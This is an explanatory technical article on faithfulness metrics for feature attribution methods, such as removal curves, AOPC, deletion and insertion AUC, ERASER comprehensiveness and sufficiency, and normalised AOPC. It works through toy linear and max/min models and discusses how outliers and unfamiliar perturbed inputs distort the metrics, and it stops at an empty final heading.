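# Faithfulness Metrics for Feature Attributions and Their Robustness to Outliers and Other Data Anomalies

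## What feature attributions claim and what a faithfulness metric checks

Feature attribution methods are techniques for explaining individual outputs of a machine-learning model. For one input, such as a loan application or a medical scan, a method gives each feature a number meant to measure how much that feature contributed to the output. The features may be columns of a table, regions of an image or words of a text. A faithfulness metric scores how well these numbers match what the model does, usually by changing some features and recording how the output changes.

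Errors in these numbers have practical consequences. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) discusses a clinician who uses an explanation to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and lenders in the United States, who by law must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. A metric meant to catch wrong reasons must still work when the data contain extreme or unusual values. Many common metrics rely on averages and correlations, which a few such values can change substantially.

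### The model score and the attribution vector

A model may produce many outputs, but a feature attribution explains a single number, the model score s(x). For a classifier, this is typically the probability of the class that the model predicts for the input x, or the logit, the raw value from which the model computes that probability. The class stays fixed when the input changes. For example, if a model labels a photograph "heron" and an altered copy "stork", the score of the altered copy is still its heron score. The attribution vector φ holds one number per feature, where a positive number means that the feature raised the score and a negative number means that it lowered it.

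Four methods for computing φ come up again and again.

The gradient method, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied to image classifiers, takes the partial derivative of the model score with respect to each feature. That derivative is the rate at which the score changes when only that feature changes very slightly.

Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, starts at a reference input x′ such as an all-black image, averages the gradient along the straight line from there to the real input, and multiplies each average by the distance the feature has travelled:

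φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂s(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The attributions then add up to s(x) − s(x′), a property the authors call completeness.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) adapted from cooperative game theory in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adds features to the input one at a time and measures how much each addition changes the expected score. A feature's attribution is the average change from adding it, taken over all possible orders of adding the features.

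*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which switches off random subsets of features, records the model's score each time, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to altered inputs closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions.

### Small changes and replacements

The gradient measures how a tiny change to a feature would affect the model's output. The other three methods, in their usual form, measure what the feature contributes compared with its absence. They represent absence with a replacement value, such as a zero, an average or a grey patch, which much of the literature calls a baseline. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) calls the two kinds of attribution "local" and "global". Since "global" elsewhere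 means an explanation of a whole model, "baseline-oriented" is a safer term for the second kind.

Their example is a forecast of capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The local attribution is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar should go into the second investment. If the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the forecast is $115,000, of which the first investment contributes $105,000 and the second $10,000. Ranking the investments by contribution therefore reverses their order of importance. Both rankings are correct, because the local attribution measures the effect of an extra dollar and the contributions measure how much of the forecast comes from each investment.

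A feature's gradient can be 0 even when the feature accounts for the whole score. Sundararajan and Taly's paper gives the example of a one-feature model whose score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, because a small change in x doesn't change the score, but Integrated Gradients with a reference of 0 attributes the full 1 to the feature. A user who reads the gradient as the feature's contribution will wrongly conclude that the model ignores its only input.

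Baseline-oriented methods can also disagree with each other. Suppose a score equals the smaller of two features, the input is (1, 3) and the reference is (0, 0). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole score to the first feature, while a Shapley calculation splits it equally between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes from a survey of such methods that none is free of assumptions, and that a heatmap means little unless its author states the reference and the other choices behind it.

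These disagreements disappear on linear models. Ancona and colleagues compared five baseline-oriented methods. They proved that the attributions of every subset of features, whatever its size, add up to the score change from removing that subset only if the model behaves linearly, and that the five methods then give identical attributions.

### A model small enough to check by hand

A linear model therefore makes a good test case, because its correct attribution is beyond dispute. Take four features and the score

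s(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃

The model does not use the fourth input feature, x₄. The input is (1, 1, 1, 1), so the model score is 6, and the replacement value is 0 for every feature.

| Feature | Score after replacing it with 0 | Drop in score | Correct attribution | Rival attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| x₂ | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| x₃ | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₄ | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct attribution is (3, 2, 1, 0). Integrated Gradients and SHAP both produce it. For a linear model with independent features, SHAP reduces to the weight times the feature's difference from its average, wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), and the average here is 0. The alternative attribution, (2, 3, 1, 0), swaps the values of the first two features. It also sums to 6, so it would pass a check of completeness alone.

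The plain gradient is also (3, 2, 1, 0), but only because each feature is one unit from its replacement value. If the replacement value were 1, replacing a feature would change nothing, so the correct attribution relative to that baseline would be (0, 0, 0, 0), but the gradient would still be (3, 2, 1, 0). A metric that replaces features therefore tests an attribution relative to a particular replacement value, and the result is hard to interpret if the attribution method uses a different one.

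### Faithful, plausible, stable

Faithfulness, or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour on a given input. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers had often conflated the two and that doing so is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual grounds. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case.

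They also showed why an explanation's usefulness to people is not evidence that it is faithful. A system could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, but the highlights would be unrelated to how the model reached its output.

If x₁ in the four-feature model were the scanner's identification number and x₂ the patient's blood pressure, the rival vector would be more plausible, because most doctors would expect blood pressure to matter more. But the model gives more weight to the scanner, and a faithful explanation has to show that.

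Stability is a separate property, which concerns whether similar inputs receive similar explanations. A method that returned (2, 3, 1, 0) for every input would be perfectly stable but still wrong here. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) points out that a poor stability score can reflect a weakness of the network rather than of the attribution method. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found that some papers use "robustness" for what others call "stability" or even "fidelity". The robustness of a metric, meaning how little a few anomalous values can shift its result, is separate from all of these.

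### Why there is no answer key

Testing a classifier is simple in principle because the test images have labels. Attributions have no such labels, and Jacovi and Goldberg explain that people cannot supply them because anyone who understood the model well enough to write down the right attribution would not need the explanation. Human annotators instead mark what the model should use, so comparing attributions with their labels tends to measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

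A common substitute for knowing which features a model uses is to draw a box around the object in a photograph and measure how much of the attribution falls inside. But a bird classifier may rely on background cues, as *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) notes, and an accurate attribution would then fall partly outside the box. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "ground truth". The first is the set of features that determine the label in the world, and the second is the set that influences the model's prediction, including any spurious correlations the model has learned. Faithfulness concerns only the second, which nobody knows in advance for a large network trained on real data. It is known for the four-feature model because the formula is given, and researchers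 can come close to that by building artificial data in which they choose the features that matter.

In all other cases, we can only query the model. An attribution implies something about how the score will respond to changes in the input, so we can make those changes and measure the response. Ancona and colleagues did this for a handwritten zero. Integrated Gradients had marked the empty centre of the digit as important, which looks sensible to a person, while a simpler method that blanks one pixel at a time had not. Looking at the two maps would not have revealed how the score changes when pixels are removed in the order each method gave. When they removed the pixels, the simpler method's choices changed the score faster at first, but those of Integrated Gradients had a larger effect after about 20 pixels.

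The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes such tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 362 publications that propose ways of scoring explanations without human subjects, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. Eighteen groups address fidelity directly, more than any other quality. Few metrics of any kind come with a clear threshold for a good score.

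### Comparison, assessment, aggregation

Shanklin and colleagues make this variety easier to describe by splitting a faithfulness metric into three parts. The comparison determines which changed inputs the metric uses, the assessment scores the model's response to each one, and the aggregation combines those scores into one number.

A simple metric for the four-feature model replaces each feature with 0 in turn (comparison), takes the absolute difference between the feature's attribution and the observed drop in the model's output (assessment), and averages the four differences (aggregation). The correct attribution scores 0, the best possible score. The rival attribution has differences of 1, 1, 0 and 0, so it scores 0.5.

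If the metric instead replaces x₁ and x₂ together and nothing else changes, the score falls by 5. Both vectors assign a total of 5 to the pair, so the metric gives both a perfect 0 and no longer distinguishes them. Whether that is a defect depends on how the attributions are used. An attribution vector can be read as a forecast of score changes, as a ranking, or as a way of picking out the few most important features, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general demand for faithfulness does not determine which reading applies. The rival vector is wrong as a forecast and as a ranking, but it correctly identifies the two most important features. Differences like these are one reason metrics can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

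### Where anomalies enter

A data anomaly is a value or input far from most of the data. It can enter a faithfulness metric at four places.

One place outliers can enter is the data being explained. The input itself may be an outlier, or outliers may distort the reference that a method compares the input against. Suppose x₁ is 0 in 99 records and 100 in one. Its average is then 1, so the SHAP formula for the input (1, 1, 1, 1) gives x₁ an attribution of 3 × (1 − 1) = 0, even though x₁ has the largest weight in the model. Without that one record, the attribution would be 3.

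Anomalies can also come from the changed inputs that the metric creates, even when the data set has none. A photograph with grey squares cut into it may be unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues warned that the model's score might drop for that reason alone. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) shows this effect in medical images, where masking irrelevant regions pushes predictions towards "healthy" even while the tumour remains visible.

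Anomalies also occur among the attribution scores. *SmoothGrad* (2017), a paper on reducing noise in gradient maps, reports that a few pixels can have gradients so far above the average that the rest of the map looks almost entirely black. It addresses this by capping values at about the 99th percentile. Capping makes the map readable, but the extreme values can still affect a metric that sums or rescales the raw attributions.

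The last place is the set of model responses that the metric combines. Most of the metrics that Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct take a mean, and one takes a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. A single extreme value can distort either one. The drops of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in the table average 1.5, but adding a fifth response of 100 would raise the average to 21.2. Such a response may well have been caused by an unfamiliar input one step earlier. Replacing the mean with a median would then remove it from the result, but would not show whether the response was extreme because the model depends heavily on the missing feature or because the input was unfamiliar.

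## Removing or restoring features in order of importance

An attribution vector implies a ranking of the features. If the ranking is right, removing the top features should lower the model score quickly, and removing the bottom features should hardly change it. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) turned this expectation into a general test for image classifiers, and many later metrics follow the same pattern.

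### The removal curve

A removal curve plots the model score as features disappear one after another. The procedure has five steps:

1. Record the model score s(x) for the unchanged input.
2. Sort the features by attribution, either from highest to lowest ("most relevant first") or from lowest to highest ("least relevant first").
3. Put the replacement value in place of the first feature on the list and record the new score.
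4. Leave that feature replaced, replace the next one as well, and record the score again.
5. Continue to the end of the list or to a preset limit, and plot the scores against the number of features removed.

For the four-feature model s(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, again with every feature at 1 and a replacement value of 0, the correct attribution (3, 2, 1, 0) and the rival (2, 3, 1, 0) have these removal curves:

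| Attribution and order | Start | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, most relevant first | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival, most relevant first | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, least relevant first | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Rival, least relevant first | 6 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Removing the most relevant features first tests whether the top-ranked features matter to the model, while removing the least relevant first tests whether the model can do without the lowest-ranked ones. An online catalogue of metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, labels these properties correctness and completeness, respectively. Completeness in this sense is unrelated to whether the attributions add up to the score.

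Samek and colleagues summarise the curve by the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, which is the average drop in score when the most relevant features go first:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [s(x) − s(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]

Here L is the number of removal steps and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input after k of them. The AOPC for a data set is the mean over its inputs, and higher is better. The correct attribution produces drops of 0, 3, 5, 6 and 6, so its AOPC is 20/5 = 4.0. The rival attribution produces drops of 0, 2, 5, 6 and 6, so its AOPC is 19/5 = 3.8.

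The gap is small because the two curves differ at only one step. No ordering of these four features gives an AOPC above 4.0 or below 2.0, and random orderings average 3.0. These limits vary by model and input, so some researchers use a normalised AOPC. Another option is to subtract the average of the most-relevant-first curve from the average of the least-relevant-first curve. The result is 2.0 for the correct attribution and 1.6 for the rival. This gap is wider because the swap worsens the rival's result on both curves.

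Samek and colleagues used AOPC to compare three kinds of heatmap on 5,040 images from each of three data sets. They divided each image into 9-by-9-pixel squares and replaced the 100 highest-ranked squares, about 16% of the image, with random pixel values. They used random values so that a region would count as highly relevant only if replacing its content in arbitrary ways lowered the score. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score backwards through the network and divides it among the units of each layer, had the highest AOPC on all three data sets.

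The gradient method did worse than a random ordering on one of the three datasets, the SUN397 scene images. The classifier had been trained on a different dataset, MIT Places, and on those test images the gradient method did beat random ordering, at least over the first steps. Samek and colleagues attribute the poor result to this mismatch, because on SUN397 the gradients describe the model in a region where it had little training. The result may therefore be due as much to the unfamiliar images as to the gradient method.

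They also found that AOPC rose along with accuracy as a network learned to classify small images. A better model can thus raise AOPC even when the attribution method stays the same, so AOPC values from different models are not comparable.

### Only the order counts

After step 2 sorts the attributions, the calculation uses only their order, and Samek and colleagues likewise define a heatmap as an ordered set of locations. Any change to the attributions that preserves their order therefore leaves the removal curve and AOPC unchanged. In the example, the vectors (0.03, 0.02, 0.01, 0), (27, 8, 1, 0) and (1000, 2, 1, 0) all score 4.0, even though the last assigns 1,000 points to x₁ when the whole model score is 6.

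Because a removal curve depends only on the order of the attributions, outliers among them have a limited effect. Suppose a numerical fault raises the attribution of the unused feature x₄ from 0 to 1,000. The feature moves to the front of the list, the curve becomes 6, 6, 3, 1, 0, and AOPC falls to 2.8. An attribution of 4 would have had the same effect, since it too would have put x₄ first. However, a removal curve cannot detect attributions that are in the right order but have the wrong sizes. Ranking also does not limit the effect of outliers in the model's responses, which enter the average at full size.

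### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, measured the area under the removal curve instead of the area over it. Their deletion metric sets pixels to zero in order of importance until the image is black, and takes the area under the curve (AUC) of the class probability:

Deletion AUC = 1/L × Σₖ₌₁ᴸ [s(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾) + s(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]/2

A low value is good. Their insertion metric starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, most important first. It applies the same formula to the rising curve, and here a high value is good.

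In the four-feature model, the deletion AUC is 1.75 for the correct attribution and 2.0 for the rival. For insertion from an all-zero input, the scores are 0, 3, 5, 6, 6 for the correct attribution (AUC 4.25) and 0, 2, 5, 6, 6 for the rival (AUC 4.0).

Deletion AUC adds little to AOPC when both use the same replacement value and the same steps. AOPC is the original score minus the plain average of the curve, and deletion AUC is an average that gives the two endpoints half weight. If removal continues until every feature is removed, all rankings share the same endpoints, so the two metrics always order the rankings the same way. They can disagree if removal stops early, as it did in Samek and colleagues' experiments.

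The DFKI catalogue points out that insertion, which restores the most relevant features first, produces the same altered inputs as removing the least relevant features first, but in reverse order. The insertion scores 0, 3, 5, 6, 6 are the third row of the table above read backwards. Insertion and deletion provide different information only when features interact. In the four-feature model, each feature adds its own amount regardless of the others, so insertion is redundant. Removing a set of features lowers the score by the same amount that restoring the set raises it, and the insertion and deletion areas always add up to 6.

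The equivalence also requires the same replacement value in both directions, but Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred image for insertion and a constant value for deletion. They explain that restoring pixels to a plain canvas can create false evidence. For example, a classifier may label an oval patch as a balloon. Starting from a blurred image reduces this problem because it has fewer sharp edges. Blurring did not work for deletion because a good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred region from its surroundings. A separate problem is that either kind of altered image may be too unlike the training data for the model's score to be meaningful.

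They tested four attribution methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with two networks. These are the results for ResNet50:

| Method | Deletion AUC (low is good) | Insertion AUC (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 |

Both metrics rank the methods in the same order, with the paper's own method, RISE, first. RISE computes its map by darkening random parts of an image and recording the class probability. The deletion metric works in a similar way, so the comparison may favour RISE.

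Insertion scores were better for ResNet50 than for VGG16, the weaker classifier, but every method had a lower, and so better, deletion AUC on VGG16. Petsiuk and colleagues' claim that the values are better for ResNet50 is therefore true only of insertion. A less confident network could produce this pattern, because a curve that starts lower has less area beneath it regardless of how good the explanation is.

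The deletion and insertion metrics do not always agree. *Making Sense of Dependence*, a 2022 paper that proposes a method called HSIC, reports that HSIC does best on deletion while RISE does best on insertion. The paper attributes this difference to the shape of the maps. A sharp map concentrates on a few decisive patches, so removing them lowers the score quickly. A spread-out map restores more of the secondary evidence early on, which helps when the starting image is empty.

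The paper prefers deletion because deletion starts at the real image, whereas insertion starts at an arbitrary image far from it. Deletion also ends far from the real image, but by then the score is often close to zero and adds little to the area under the curve. The argument is reasonable, though deletion is also the metric on which the paper's own method outperforms the others.

### Searching for the best ordering

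Only the order of the features affects the area, so one can search directly for the ordering with the best area, without an attribution method. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does this and shows that, under a monotonicity assumption, the best ordering also gives the best subset of features at every size.

A single ordering can give the best subset of every size only if each best subset contains all the smaller ones. This fails for s = 2x₁ + 5x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) when features are restored to an all-zero input. The best single feature is x₁, which brings the score to 2, and the best pair is x₂ and x₃, which brings it to 5. The ordering with the largest insertion area begins with x₂ and x₃, so restoring its top-ranked feature alone leaves the score at 0. This ordering would give a poor answer to a reader who wants only the single most important feature.

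### Settings that change the result

Researchers drawing a removal curve must choose a replacement value, how many features to remove at each step and how to summarise the curve. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) show that an ordinary change to one of these choices can reverse a comparison between attribution methods. They scored three methods on handwritten digits, where lower scores are better. When they replaced pixels with uniform noise, the gradient method came first with 20.23, ahead of Kernel SHAP with 23.94 and LRP with 25.19. When they blurred the pixels instead, LRP moved from last to first with 19.31, and the gradient method scored 22.96.

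They also describe a trade-off in the step size. Small steps require many runs of the model, and changing only a few pixels at a time can trigger adversarial effects, in which a tiny alteration causes a large change in the output. Large steps make the curve coarse, which can hide differences between attributions. In the four-feature model, removing two features at a time gives 6, 1, 0 for both the correct attribution and the rival.

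### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

A curve is unnecessary if the explanation simply picks out a set of features. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two metrics for such sets as part of a benchmark of seven text data sets. They call the chosen words a rationale, R:

Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's probability for its prediction when the rationale is removed, so a higher value is better. Sufficiency is the drop when the model sees only the rationale, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Either value can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident without the words that supposedly explain its prediction.

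DeYoung and colleagues apply these metrics to an attribution vector by taking the k words with the highest attributions, where k is the average length of the rationales that people marked in the same data set. The result depends on k. In the four-feature model, removing only the top feature gives a comprehensiveness of 3 for the correct attribution and 2 for the rival, but removing the top two gives 5 for both. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also average each metric over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, and call these averages AOPC too.

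On movie reviews, LIME had an average comprehensiveness of 0.187, against 0.142 for gradients, 0.129 for attention weights (the weights with which the network combines its words) and 0.058 for random scores. Attention weights agreed best with the words people marked, which fits the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. On a harder data set of clinical-trial reports, where the model performed poorly, all four values were between −0.002 and 0.046. DeYoung and colleagues conclude that orderings tend to differ only marginally in score when the model is weak. A low score on a weak model is therefore poor evidence against an attribution method.

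The two metrics can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues construct a four-feature model with a score of 20 in which this happens:

| Features named | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ and x₃ | 5 | 15 | 7 | 13 |
| x₃ and x₄ | 1 | 19 | 6 | 14 |

The model's score drops more without x₃ and x₄ but is slightly higher with x₂ and x₃ alone. The example does not rely on odd behaviour, such as removing a feature raising the score.

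### Adding noise instead of removing features

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, a benchmark for models of tabular data, keep every feature in place and disturb some of them with a small amount of Gaussian noise. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) is the average size of the resulting change when the noise affects only the k highest-ranked features. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) is the average change when it affects all the others:

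PGIₖ = E[|s(x) − s(x′)|], with noise on the top k features

PGUₖ = E[|s(x) − s(x′)|], with noise on the remaining features

Higher PGI and lower PGU indicate a more faithful attribution. Agarwal and colleagues report the area under each quantity as k varies. Both metrics use the absolute change in the score, so a rise counts as much as a fall, unlike in the other metrics of this section. With k = 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the correct attribution in the four-feature model has a PGI of 0.24 and a PGU of 0.18, while the rival has a PGI of 0.16 and a PGU of 0.25.

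Because the noise is small, these metrics favour local attributions, such as gradients, over baseline-oriented ones, such as SHAP. This probably explains why, in the benchmark, gradients had a PGI of 0.076 for a logistic regression model on a credit data set, while SHAP had 0.045, barely above the 0.039 of random attributions. In a linear model, SHAP multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from its average, but the model's response to a little noise depends only on the weight. SHAP can therefore describe the contributions correctly and still score poorly.

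Integrated Gradients also scored 0.076 and agreed perfectly with the model's coefficients. This suggests the benchmark used a version without the final multiplication by the difference between the input and the baseline.

### When either of two features is enough

The differences between these metrics are easiest to see with redundant features. Suppose the score is the larger of two features, s = max(x₁, x₂), the input is (1, 1), and removed features are set to 0. Removing either feature alone leaves the score at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0.

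Suppose an explanation names only x₁. Its comprehensiveness is 1 − 1 = 0, the same as for a feature the model ignores. Its sufficiency is also 1 − 1 = 0, which here is the best possible value. Both results are correct, because removing x₁ does not lower the score while x₂ is present, and x₁ alone is enough to support the full score. But it would be wrong to infer from the comprehensiveness that the model ignores x₁, or from the sufficiency that it relies on nothing else. Naming both features gives a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0, the best value on each.

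The results reverse if the model needs both features, as with s = min(x₁, x₂). Removing x₁ and keeping only x₁ both lower the score from 1 to 0, so an attribution that names only x₁ has a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 1.

Redundancy is common in real data. *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* (2019) gives the example of a photograph of two zebras, in which either animal's stripes support the label "zebra". Shanklin and colleagues describe a credit model that applies a penalty if either of two factors is adverse. When both are adverse, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so a method that tests factors one at a time attributes the penalty to neither.

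Adding a third feature that the model ignores, again with the value 1, shows what this does to the curves:

| Ranking | Scores during removal | AOPC | Scores during insertion | Insertion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 |

AOPC does not penalise moving the ignored feature from second place to first, because the score stays at 1 until both useful features are removed. Insertion AUC penalises that move, but it does not penalise placing the ignored feature between x₁ and x₂, because restoring x₁ already brings back the full score. Computing both metrics is therefore worthwhile for anyone who suspects redundancy.

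When features are redundant, adding small noise to them may not change a model's output at all. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes a network with two inputs that keeps its full output at (1, 1) when either input drops to 0. Its output is constant wherever the inputs add up to more than 1, so noise too small to leave that region has no effect, even if it is added to both inputs. PGI is therefore 0 for every ranking.

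*Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) argues that an explanation should give equal credit to two features that are each sufficient and contribute equally. None of the metrics in this section can be used to check whether it does. With x₃ at 0, attributions of 0.51 and 0.49 for x₁ and x₂ produce the same ranking as 0.99 and 0.01, and therefore the same score.

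## Correcting removal curves for scale, sign and low-ranked features

The area under or over a removal curve depends on more than the quality of the attribution. Some models allow larger drops than others. Features that raise the score can cancel out features that lower it. A steep fall may also mean that the replacement value corrupted the input, regardless of which features it replaced. Researchers have proposed a correction for each of these problems. The corrections still use the attributions only to rank features, whereas magnitude-aligned scoring also uses the sizes of the attributions.

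### The range a model allows

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, rescale AOPC by its limits for the model and input in question, which are 2.0 and 4.0 for the four-feature model:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible AOPC) / (highest possible AOPC − lowest possible AOPC)

NAOPC is 1 for the best ordering and 0 for the worst. The rival attribution scores (3.8 − 2.0)/(4.0 − 2.0) = 0.9. Doubling the model score doubles the rival's AOPC to 7.6 and moves the limits to 4.0 and 8.0, so its NAOPC stays at 0.9. This invariance holds only for linear rescaling. Squaring the model score changes the rival's NAOPC to 0.88, so the choice between a probability and a logit can still affect the result.

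Edin and colleagues use four small models, each with a score of 1 when all features are 1, to show how much the limits can vary. They leave the zero drop at the start of the curve out of AOPC, which changes the raw values but not NAOPC.

| Model score | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 max(x₁, x₂) + 0.3 max(x₃, x₄) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
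| 0.7 min(x₁, x₂) + 0.3 min(x₃, x₄) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The correct attribution scores 0.75 on the first model and 0.90 on the second. The second score is higher only because that model relies mostly on one feature. Scores differ even more between the two models with interactions. The worst possible ranking for the "min" model scores 0.65, higher than the best possible score for the "max" model.

The highest possible AOPC also varies between real networks. On short Yelp reviews, it was around 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so an AOPC of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first model but poor for the second.

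Finding the limits exactly means comparing every ordering, and 12 features already have about 479 million. The score after several removals does not depend on their order, so one model run for each of the 4,096 subsets would supply all the necessary numbers, but this too soon becomes impractical as texts get longer. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues approximate the limits with a beam search, which follows only the B most promising orderings:

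1. Remove each feature on its own and keep the B removals with the largest drops.
2. Extend each of these orderings by every remaining feature, and add the new drop to its running total.
3. Keep the B orderings with the largest totals, and repeat until no features are left.

A second search finds the lower limit by keeping the smallest totals. Searching takes about B × N² model runs for N features. With B = 5, this took about a minute for a 100-word text on a data-centre GPU and about ten minutes for a 512-token text. A beam width of 5 was enough for four of the five data sets, but the AG-News collection of news articles needed B = 1,000.

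Edin and colleagues suspect that AG-News contains groups of words that matter only when removed together. The "max" model in the table shows why this would be a problem. Every first removal gives a drop of 0, so a search with B = 1 may start with x₃. It then takes x₄, which gives the largest available drop, and arrives at an upper limit of 0.40 instead of 0.60. A ranking that starts with x₁ and x₂ would then have an NAOPC of 3.7 on a scale that should end at 1.

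Edin and colleagues tested how much normalisation matters by applying eight attribution methods to twelve language models. They compared the rankings before and after normalisation using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Sufficiency here means the AOPC when the least relevant words are removed first.

| Data set | Ranking of models: comprehensiveness | Ranking of models: sufficiency | Ranking of methods: comprehensiveness | Ranking of methods: sufficiency |
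|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation mainly changed the ranking of the models and had little effect on the ranking of the attribution methods. The lowest value, 0.25, comes from a data set with only three models. Edin and colleagues found eleven papers at leading conferences that compare raw AOPC across models, and argue that those papers' conclusions may need to be re-evaluated. They did not rerun the studies, so it is unclear which conclusions would change.

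On a single input, normalisation cannot reorder attribution methods, because they all share the same limits. It can reorder them in an average over inputs, because it gives every input equal weight, even those on which the model's score can hardly vary. Suppose AOPC can range from 0 to 0.8 on one input and from 0 to 0.02 on another. Method A scores 0.70 and 0.005, and method B scores 0.60 and 0.015. A has the higher average AOPC, 0.35 against 0.31, but B has the higher average NAOPC, 0.75 against 0.56. The ranking changes because of the second input, where the scores differ by only 0.01. In the extreme case, both orderings have the same AOPC and NAOPC is undefined (0/0), as with s = max(x₁, x₂) and no other features.

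### Two language models with equal accuracy

Even with a common scale, two models may respond differently to damaged inputs. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) compared BERT and RoBERTa, two closely related language models, on four text-classification tasks. They masked words in order of Integrated Gradients attribution until the predicted class changed. Their fidelity score is 1 minus the average share of words masked by that point. If the class never changes, the text gets the worst possible score.

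BERT and RoBERTa were about equally accurate at detecting toxic Wikipedia comments, with F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7 out of 100. Yet fidelity was 30.4% for BERT and 11.8% for RoBERTa. RoBERTa's prediction never changed on 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT.

These figures imply that the whole gap comes from the comments that never changed class. Among the other comments, BERT's prediction changed after about 67% of the words on average and RoBERTa's after about 16%, which would put RoBERTa ahead. This comparison is also unfair because the two averages cover different comments.

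About 91% of the comments in the collection are harmless, and deleting words from a harmless comment is unlikely to make it toxic. A model that keeps its prediction is therefore behaving sensibly, but the metric penalises its explanations. Crothers and colleagues suggest calling the measured property "sensitivity to iterative masking". They accept such metrics for comparing explanations of one model but advise against using them to compare models.

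NAOPC only partly resolves this objection, because its limits are computed from the same kind of masked text. If a model responds erratically to such text, its limits will be erratic too. This probably happened with GPT-2 in Edin and colleagues' experiments. GPT-2 has no mask token, so they replaced words with its end-of-text marker, and the model's scores were similar whether they replaced the most or the least relevant words first. They suspect that the marker quickly made the text unlike anything in GPT-2's training data. Normalisation is therefore necessary but not sufficient for comparing models.

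### When contributions cancel

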